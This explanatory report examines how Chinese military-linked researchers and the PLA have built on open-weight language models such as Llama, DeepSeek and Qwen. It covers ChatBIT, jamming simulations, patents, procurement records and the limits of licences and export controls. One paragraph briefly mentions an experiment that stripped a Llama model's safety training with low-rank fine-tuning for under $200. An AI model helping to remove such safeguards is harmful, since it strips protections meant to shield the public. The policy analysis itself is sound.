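# How Open-Weight AI Models Have Been Used in Rival States' Military and Frontier AI Programs

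## What does it mean to build on another country's open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone, in any country, can download, run and alter. The American company Meta has released the Llama family of open-weight language models, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek now publish some of the strongest. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and its architecture. Researchers with links to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also used Llama to make a military chatbot called ChatBIT. American companies now build products on Chinese models. "Building on" a model can mean several different things, and how much it helps a rival depends on what the rival takes from the release.

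### What weights are, and why they are expensive

A language model computes its output by passing text, in numerical form, through layers of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model predicts wrongly during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so a copy of them contains all of it.

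Most of the learning happens in the first stage, pretraining. Developers train the model on a huge and varied body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. DeepSeek trained the 1.6 trillion parameters of its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The later stages, called post-training, adapt the base model to work as an assistant, write code or reason step by step.

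Pretraining also accounts for most of the cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model in GPU hours, each equal to one graphics chip working for one hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, so pretraining made up about 96% of the final run. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the whole run came to $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek used relatively little computing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

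Base training has taken a smaller share of the computing since developers began training models to reason at length. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the figures for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million GPU hours, and the further training of its reasoning version took about 97,000, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3 was over 500 to 1, though the comparison is loose because the two laboratories worked differently. Base training still took far more computing than the later training, and developers who build on a released base model don't have to repeat it.

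### Downloading a model and renting one

When a company keeps its model's weights closed, customers send text to its servers and receive text back, but they never hold the model itself. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes what changes when a developer publishes the weights. Outsiders can customise the model beyond what the developer intended. The developer can no longer see who uses it or withdraw it. Users can also run it on their own machines without sharing their data with the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks and presumably matters even more to an army.

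A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The French company Mistral, by contrast, distributed one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down.

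Licence terms are a weak control on how others use an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the reported Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. It also distinguishes open-weight from open-source release. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and part of the code, so a recipient can change the model freely but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

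### Four ways to use a release

The simplest way to build on an open-weight model is to run it unchanged. This saves the cost of training and requires no training data, but it does require chips and people who can make the model work on them. Some open models fit on a personal device, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 284 billion parameters, which at four bits each would fill 142 gigabytes of memory on their own. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on a server with two processors, a terabyte of memory and AMD MI250 accelerators. DeepSeek had stored most of the weights in a compact four-bit format, and unpacking them during each computation was one of the main causes of delay. An organisation with older or second-choice chips can expect to work through similar problems.

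In fine-tuning, the developer goes a step further and continues training the released model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering another model's weights. The developer avoids pretraining but has to supply the specialised data, such as a military's own reports or manuals, which no foreign release contains. The staff time required is easy to underestimate. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings because, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), theory offers little guidance and the right settings depend on the base model. Removing a model's safeguards is much easier than training it for specialised work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing.

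That experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the size used as an example in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the layer computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The 8 is the "rank", which limits how complicated the correction can be. B starts as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly as it did before.

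LoRA is based on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task takes only a simple change to its weights. Tests by Hu and colleagues supported this. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, training 0.8 million parameters this way gave an average score of 89.0 on a set of language tasks, compared with 88.9 for retraining all 355 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But anyone who runs the adapted model still needs the 350-gigabyte base model, because the small file doesn't work without it.

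In distillation, the third use, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, the teacher. Here the open-weight release serves as the student. The developer again avoids pretraining, and may also avoid much of the computation needed to teach the model to reason. In Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, 87% of the energy for the training specific to reasoning went into generating practice answers for reinforcement learning (training by reward). A student that imitates a teacher's finished reasoning can skip most of that. The developer does need a teacher, either its own model or somebody else's that it can query. Researchers have succeeded with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but larger efforts are expensive. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million accelerator hours to generate and filter synthetic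 training data. Distillation spreads a capability that some teacher already has, and does not by itself produce a model better than the best existing one.

A model is easy to confuse with the smaller models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its own V3 base model, then used R1's outputs to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A table in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, which gives Meta far too much credit.

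The last route is to copy the published design, including the architecture, the training methods and whatever else the developer has written down, and train new weights. DeepSeek did this with its own work when it kept two main components of V3 for V4 and pretrained again from the start. Another country's laboratory can do the same with a foreign design. It still needs the data, chips and engineers for a full pretraining run, but it can avoid many of the experiments that led to the design. Searches for good settings, failed runs and comparisons of alternatives took 82% of the computing for Olmo 3, or 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU hours. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs account for 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. A laboratory that copied a finished design and got it right first time could in principle skip most of the experimentation. In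 practice, laboratories have to redo some of the tuning for new data and different chips.

A model that copies only another model's design is not a derivative, because it contains none of the earlier model's weights. Copying a design does not strictly require open weights either, since a detailed technical paper may be enough. Closing the weights while continuing to publish such papers would therefore do little to prevent this kind of copying.

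### Who counts as a rival

Most of the literature is written from an American perspective, with China as the rival. Luong describes the two countries as competing over AI in a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, and much of the evidence comes from American committees, agencies and think tanks concerned with that contest. But each country builds on the other's models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough to compete with leading American systems. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, as the three companies at the centre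 of the inquiry. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese.

Beijing has a similar worry. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping urged openness and sharing in AI but also called for security and controllability. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. In this report, a rival is a state that competes in military or frontier AI with the country that released the model, so either China or the United States can be the rival. A company in a rival state is separate from the state itself, so little can be inferred about the Pentagon from Airbnb's use of a Chinese model, or about the PLA from a Shanghai start-up's use of Llama.

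### The dispute, and the quantity it turns on

Tiered openness is a proposal to let developers publish narrow or weak models and keep general or strong ones closed. In Toh and Jain's version, deliberately limited teaching models have downloadable weights, conditions tighten as capability rises, and frontier models have no public weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would allow full release only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after outsiders have removed the safeguards or retrained the model for harm. Those who want governments to limit or ban the open release of general-purpose models object that any open tier gives rivals general capability. A small language model is still general even if it is weak, and a foreign laboratory can fine-tune it, distil a stronger model into it or connect it to software tools. Toh and Jain accept that derivatives escape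 the original safety tests, but hold that for weak models the possible harm is limited and the benefits of openness outweigh it. Others would not restrict release at all on present evidence. The US government took this position in 2024, when NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against limiting the availability of weights.

Knowing how much sooner a program reached a capability than it would have with its next-best starting point would help show how much an open-weight model contributed. This counterfactual speed-up differs from the amount of pretraining the program avoided. A team that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3's base model avoids 2.664 million GPU hours of pretraining, but the release barely speeds the team up if an equally good base was available from someone else. NTIA applied a similar test to risk, counting only the risk a new release adds beyond that from closed models,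 other technologies and weights already in circulation.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple way to calculate the delay caused by withholding an AI model. Withholding delays only actors who have no other route to a comparable model, so the calculation is based on the time each actor needs to obtain an adequate substitute. If substitutes arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year, the expected wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). The paper's baseline for a sophisticated adversary is λ = 0.95, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, which gives an expected wait of about 1.05 years and a 15% chance of still having no substitute after two years.

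The rates for separate routes add together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual rate of 0.95 consists of 0.35 for developing a base model at home and 0.60 for waiting until somebody else releases one. Without the second route, the expected wait would rise from 1.05 years to 2.9. If home development instead made up 0.90 of the 0.95, losing the second route would add less than a month. Two people who agree about what a rival downloaded can therefore disagree about whether the download mattered, because they disagree about how quickly the rival could have obtained a base model by other routes.

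"Adequate" also has to mean adequate for a particular task. In Commey's example, an AI model may be a fair substitute when the task is finding software vulnerabilities but a poor one when it is carrying out an intrusion unaided. The formal model also depends on the routes being independent, which is doubtful for China. If a Chinese laboratory's own base models drew on Llama, then keeping Llama closed would have slowed the development of the substitute as well, and the speed-up from Meta's release would be larger than a list of the available alternatives suggests.

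## What did Chinese military-linked researchers build on Llama?

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence built by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. Two of them worked for the PLA's leading research body, which makes ChatBIT the clearest case of the Chinese military's own researchers building on an American open-weight model. Other Chinese teams have used Llama in a radar-jamming simulation, in a study of simulated troops and in patent applications. There is no public evidence that Chinese forces have put any of this work into service.

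### How the team made ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT and was published in *National Defense Technology*, a Chinese-language journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and a fourth works at Minzu University. The other two belong to the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body: Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The authors credit a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation. On this evidence, ChatBIT looks more like an academic project with military co-authors than a weapons programme.

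The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of published material such as news reports, technical papers and social media posts. They wrote that general language models hallucinate (make false statements fluently) too badly for analysts to rely on them. To build ChatBIT, they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on about 100,000 dialogue records about military subjects. They gathered the records online, and there is no sign that the training data included secret PLA files.

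The fullest English account of the paper is *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) by Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Cheung cites the paper when explaining LoRA, a method that needs less computing power than full fine-tuning, which suggests that the researchers used it. He also relays two of the paper's examples. When the researchers asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while the comparison model, Vicuna-13B, gave a wrong answer. When they asked how a weapon's "combat power contribution rate" relates to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT answered in depth and Vicuna superficially. The researchers chose these examples themselves, and an analyst could answer the first question with a search engine.

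In November 2024, Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang brought the paper to wide attention with *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They reported that the researchers planned to explore using ChatBIT beyond question answering, for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not specify whether anyone had put the model into service. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities, and neither the researchers nor their institutions answered requests for comment.

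### What the test scores measure

The evidence that ChatBIT works well is a comparison with Vicuna-13B on four automatic metrics. ChatBIT scored higher by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results that their model gives more accurate and reliable information in military dialogue.

That conclusion goes beyond what the scores can support. All four measure how much the wording of a model's answer overlaps with that of a reference answer. BLEU, originally a machine translation metric, is based on the share of word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for answers that are too short. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.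 Researchers usually report all four on a scale up to 100, so gaps of two or three points are modest.

A word-overlap score is a poor way to detect hallucination, the problem the team set out to solve. If the reference answer is "The radar has a range of 400 kilometres", the wrong answer "The radar has a range of 40 kilometres" matches seven of the eight words. It scores far higher than "It can detect targets 400 kilometres away", which is right but matches only two. A fine-tuned model also tends to pick up the phrasing of its training data, which raises its score if the reference answers have a similar style. To show that ChatBIT would help an intelligence officer, the team would have needed experts to check its answers for errors, or a trial in which analysts did real tasks with and without it.

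Vicuna was also a weak model to compare against. LMSYS, an academic group, made it by fine-tuning the same LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) says the training cost about $300 and warns that the model may fall short on factual accuracy. The base model was trained on little Chinese text. Meta removed non-English pages from the web crawl that made up 67% of the training data and added Wikipedia in 20 languages, none of them Chinese, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the model. If the ChatBIT team's dialogues were mostly in Chinese, as seems likely, some of ChatBIT's lead may reflect training in Chinese rather than military skill.

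The comparison therefore gives a rough idea of what military dialogues added to LLaMA-13B compared with general ones. To measure what LLaMA-13B itself contributed, the team would also have had to fine-tune a Chinese base model, such as ChatGLM from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, on the same 100,000 records and compare the two models.

### Two errors in accounts of ChatBIT

The 90% figure in news coverage of ChatBIT, which could be read as comparing ChatBIT with OpenAI's GPT-4, comes from a test of Vicuna, a model that ChatBIT outperformed. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4", while Cheung wrote that Vicuna allegedly had 90% of GPT-4's performance. But Vicuna's developers, LMSYS, had compared it with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, using GPT-4 to grade the answers. Across 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points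 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. LMSYS described this as a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". ChatBIT beat Vicuna by a few points on a measure of word overlap, which does not show how its capabilities compare with GPT-4's.

Accounts also disagree about which Llama the team used. Meta released the original LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. One version of the Reuters story names the base model as Llama 2 13B but dates its release to February 2023. The Japan Times version has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", and the Pakistan Today version has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung writes that the base model derives from Llama 2, but also says it was trained on one trillion tokens and cites the February 2023 LLaMA paper.

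The base model was almost certainly the original LLaMA rather than Llama 2, and the token count is the best way to tell them apart. Meta trained the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.0 trillion tokens. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) lists 2.0 trillion for the Llama 2 model of the same size. Cheung's description therefore fits the original in everything except the name, and the release date in Reuters fits the original too. The Chinese paper has "LLaMA-13B" in both its Chinese and English abstracts, again without a 2, and its comparison model was a derivative of the original.

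The difference matters because the original Llama was weaker than Llama 2. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the Llama 2 paper reports scores of 46.9% for the original 13B model, 54.8% for its Llama 2 counterpart and 86.4% for GPT-4. ChatBIT's base model was sixteen months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared.

### Radar jamming and simulated troops

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state conglomerate that builds military aircraft, tried to train software to choose how an aircraft under threat should jam enemy radar. Peng Haojie and three co-authors published the study in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024. Such software is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries many actions in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. According to Cheung, the AVIC team added Llama 2 as a layer above the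 agents. The language model set the overall jamming parameters, and the agents made quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. In one simulation, this raised the reward scores by about 25–31%.

The published paper reports a simulation. The researchers define the reward themselves, so a 30% rise means that the agent did better by their formula, not that 30% more aircraft would survive. The result also depends on how closely the simulated radars behave like American or Taiwanese ones, which the reward score does not measure.

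Press coverage made the work sound closer to use. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, describes a joint project of Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter. It doesn't name Llama, but the journal, month and subject match those of the AVIC paper. According to the article, the system could revise its tactics up to ten times a second and outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and skilled human operators. The article also says the researchers trained the language model partly on classified combat logs, weapons inventories and manuals. If so, the AVIC team combined a foreign base model with data that only a military or its contractors hold, which the ChatBIT team apparently did not do.

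The research team calls its work experimental, according to EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”*, although the full headline describes a system that "can attack enemy radars". The article also lists chip production, miniaturisation and security as unsolved problems. In a June 2026 journal article on a related field, engineers at the Chengdu institute warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*, a company blog post based on newspaper reporting. The ChatBIT team had hoped to fix the same fault two years earlier.

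In August 2024, Li Guangyun and two colleagues at an institute of China North Industries Group (NORINCO), a state arms maker under US sanctions, presented a conference paper on computer-generated forces, the simulated units that fight alongside or against human trainees in military exercises. Scripted units quickly become predictable. The researchers proposed using a language model to read the state of the simulated battlefield and choose actions that fit the mission, which would make the units' behaviour more varied. They illustrated a training loop for Llama 2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model. Cheung reports no test results, so the work counts as a design study for a training tool.

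Chinese researchers have also studied Llama for use in domestic security. Pomfret and Pang mention a June 2024 paper on using it for "intelligence policing", which means processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Cheung adds that police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were among those studying such methods. Because these are police projects, we can learn little from them about the PLA, but they suggest that Llama was a common choice for Chinese state researchers in 2024.

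### Patent applications that cite Llama and BLOOM

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, collected patent applications in which several PLA bodies proposed using generative AI for intelligence work. Three applications from late 2024 cite Meta's models.

In September 2024 the AMS Systems Engineering Institute applied to patent a way of summarising open-source intelligence with a large language model and several smaller ones. In October the National University of Defense Technology applied to patent a method for processing satellite imagery. In its worked example, a user asks for information about reconnaissance targets, and a software agent works out which satellite data it needs, prepares the data and analyses the target area. The applicants refer repeatedly to Llama 2 7B and to Code Llama 7B, Meta's model for programming. In December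 the Military Science Information Research Center applied to patent a way of fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The first-named inventor is Geng Guotong of the ChatBIT team. The inventors cite Llama and BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international BigScience project, as well as the Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan.

A patent application is weaker evidence of use than a paper with results. Applicants describe what an invention could do and often list every model that might fill a given role, partly to broaden the claim. The September filing, for example, lists Llama alongside Google DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which Touvron and colleagues had described in the LLaMA paper as not publicly available. The PLA institute is very unlikely to have run those two, so its list is not a record of what it used. The October filing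 is better evidence because it repeatedly refers to two specific small models that anyone could download.

Haver judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence tools. She did not test the applicants' technical claims, and she warns that developers and sellers of such tools have reason to exaggerate. In October 2024 the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, another part of NORINCO, applied to patent a military language model that would learn from human, signals and satellite intelligence as well as published material. This plan was much more ambitious than ChatBIT, and the academy based it on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. Institutes within NORINCO were therefore working with both American and Chinese base models.

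The closest thing to a finished product with a link to Llama comes from DataExa, a private contractor in Xiamen whose reported clients include PLA theatre commands. The company advertises a "Tianji military large model" and claims that it serves more than 70 military uses. In October 2023, DataExa said it had developed Tianji on a software platform that integrates ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. Footage of the interface from the following month indicates that the intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, and in September 2024 DataExa filed a patent application for fine-tuning a military model with Qwen as the base. Llama was available to DataExa's engineers, but it is unclear what they did with it. All of this happened before early 2025, when the PLA very likely began to adopt DeepSeek's models.

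### Meta's reply, and how much the work matters

In response to the Reuters story, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) reproduces another statement from Meta, which called the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American open-source model irrelevant. Meta argued that China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

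"Outdated" was a fair description of the model behind ChatBIT. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than three months before the Reuters story, and claimed that it rivalled the best closed models. "Single" was inaccurate for Chinese military research as a whole, since the story also mentioned the AVIC work on Llama 2. Counting the NORINCO paper and the October patent application, at least four Meta models appear in Chinese military research from 2024. The rest of the statement is an argument that China would have had comparable models anyway. The ChatBIT work doesn't show whether that is true, because the researchers never tried another base model.

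Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the ChatBIT researchers had achieved, calling their 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data, and Meta had already pretrained the base model on one trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B on fewer conversations than ChatBIT had records, scored 694 points to LLaMA-13B's 513 when GPT-4 graded both in LMSYS's test. Pineau's criticism is stronger when applied to knowledge. A hundred thousand short exchanges can teach a model to answer like a military analyst, but they contain only a small part of what an analyst knows, and a model that has learned the style without the facts may hallucinate more convincingly.

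Cheung told Reuters that the work was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been systematically studying open-source language models, especially Meta's, and trying to use them for military purposes. That would matter even if ChatBIT performed poorly. The range of institutions supports Cheung's assessment, since researchers at AVIC, NORINCO and two AMS bodies all worked with Llama in the same year, on problems from intelligence to electronic warfare. They knew the model's weaknesses, including its general-purpose training data and poor grasp of Chinese, and still thought it worth adapting. Cheung goes further in print, writing that the adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", but two research papers, a conference proposal and a handful of patent applications don't establish that. They do show that military researchers had learned to adapt a foreign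 model. That experience is useful even if every prototype failed, because the same techniques work on any later open-weight model.

Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the story as evidence of the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls to AI. William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Pomfret and Pang that the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too closely for China to be shut out of new developments.

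### Why the licence did not stop it

Reuters quotes Meta's terms as prohibiting the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Chinese military researchers used Llama despite the prohibition and published papers under their own names.

A licence is a legal promise that nothing in the model's files enforces. Meta could not see what the ChatBIT team did with its copy of the model. The public learned of the project because the team described it in a journal, which a unit that wanted to keep its work secret would not have done. Even then, Reuters did not report it until about five months later.

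Meta also could not do much once it knew, because it could not withdraw the copies. It could in principle sue for breach of its licence, but it would probably have to win its case against a PLA research academy in a Chinese court, and the Chinese state has strong reasons to protect the academy's work. Neither of Meta's replies to the story mentioned legal action.

Other parts of the same licence are easier to enforce. Meta requires any service with more than 700 million users to obtain a separate licence. A company that large operates in public and usually has assets and business partners in countries where Meta can sue, so it has much to lose by ignoring the rule. The ban on military use similarly constrains American defence contractors, which care about their legal position and their relations with suppliers. On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it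 was making Llama available for US national security work, with partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. Meyer doubts that the announcement was a reaction to ChatBIT, since Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days. With Meta's permission, Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is similar to what the ChatBIT team had in mind.

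## Which open models does the Chinese military seek and use now?

When Chinese military units ask suppliers for AI software, the language models they name are now Chinese. They name DeepSeek's models most often, followed by Alibaba's Qwen. A few notices mention Zhipu AI's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi, or MiniMax's models. All five companies publish weights, so a unit can run their models on a network with no link to the internet. Public documents show fairly well what the PLA wants from these models, but they show little about what it has received and almost nothing about how well any of it works.

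### From Llama to Chinese models

The best-documented Llama projects date from 2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The next month, the arms maker NORINCO unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). By May, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, had told Chinese media that his team used DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites this as a sign of support from top engineers.

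Comparing the papers of 2024 with the tenders of 2025 makes the switch look more sudden than it was. In October 2024, the National University of Defense Technology applied for its patent citing Llama 2. That same month, another part of the military was already asking for GLM on an office network, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency account of a congressional report. Researchers can use whichever model is convenient for a paper or patent application, while purchasing officers often work under rules that require domestic technology.

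Chinese models serve Beijing's goal of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on Western technology. PLA researchers also say DeepSeek needs less computing power, which lets them run advanced reasoning on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the PLA still draws on American technology. In 2025, a PLA laboratory requested "DeepSeek-70B", which is almost certainly a derivative of Llama. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) also reports that military researchers have trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models.

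### What the procurement reviews counted

Procurement records are reasonable evidence that DeepSeek was the PLA's favourite in 2025. For an October 2025 report, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The same week, Cheung and Lau reported for the Jamestown Foundation that they had found "dozens" of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The two counts are not independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its findings early. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. Reuters's twelve-to-one ratio also rests on so few documents that a handful of unseen tenders could change it considerably.

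Even "dozens" is a tiny share of military purchasing. Cheung and Lau say that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would make about 4.5 million in six months. If 50 of them named DeepSeek, that would be one in 90,000. The daily figure is hard to reconcile with Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), which draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, or roughly 400 a day. The platform's total may include amendments and results, or Datenna, a data company, may collect only some of the notices. DeepSeek's share of either total would show little about how important AI is to the PLA, because the PLA also buys food, fuel and furniture. The trend is more informative. Jamestown found that DeepSeek notices became more frequent through 2025 and that new military uses kept appearing.

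Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the largest published sample, but its main study stops just before DeepSeek became famous. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The team found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, then read a large subset and checked the relevant passages against the Chinese. Most requests had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which the team took as a sign of experiments and prototypes. The team did not count requests by technique or task. They also withheld citations to individual notices, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their reading.

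CSET researchers have since looked at later notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick (Emerging Technology Observatory, April 2026), draws on thousands of documents from three years and cites requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and others. The article leaves the full account of language models to a study that CSET had yet to publish. It quotes individual tenders but gives no totals for each model, so CSET's published work doesn't show how far DeepSeek leads Qwen.

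The newest evidence comes from a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China released in November 2026. Most of the report concerns American companies that use Chinese models, but the investigators also examined PLA purchasing records and added an annex on Zhipu. They wanted Washington to restrict Chinese models, which gave them a reason to pick alarming notices. But some of the records they cite are dull, and the range of models is wider than in the 2025 reviews. The report also has a classified annex, so the public findings may be only part of what the committees know.

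All of these reviews are limited because a tender shows only what a buyer wants. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products it read about, or whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs. Award notices are better evidence because they show that a buyer chose a supplier, though not that the finished system worked. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* describes a CSET study of 2,857 such notices from 2023 and 2024, naming 1,560 winning organisations. CSET did not match these awards to its 9,000 requests, so the two totals do not give a success rate. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, although CSET found that state-owned companies still led AI-related defence procurement overall. The private winners included Shanxi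 100 Trust, whose computing hardware runs mainly on Huawei chips.

The tenders can also understate the PLA's use of open models. Classified projects do not appear on a public platform, and an engineer with a suitable server can download DeepSeek or Qwen for free and start using it without a tender. The procurement record therefore mostly covers hardware and the work of building models into larger systems. Informal use could be much wider than the tenders suggest.

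A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The accusation may be true, but tenders that name DeepSeek are poor evidence for it, because a contractor can install an open-weight model without its developer's help or knowledge.

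### Hospitals and offices

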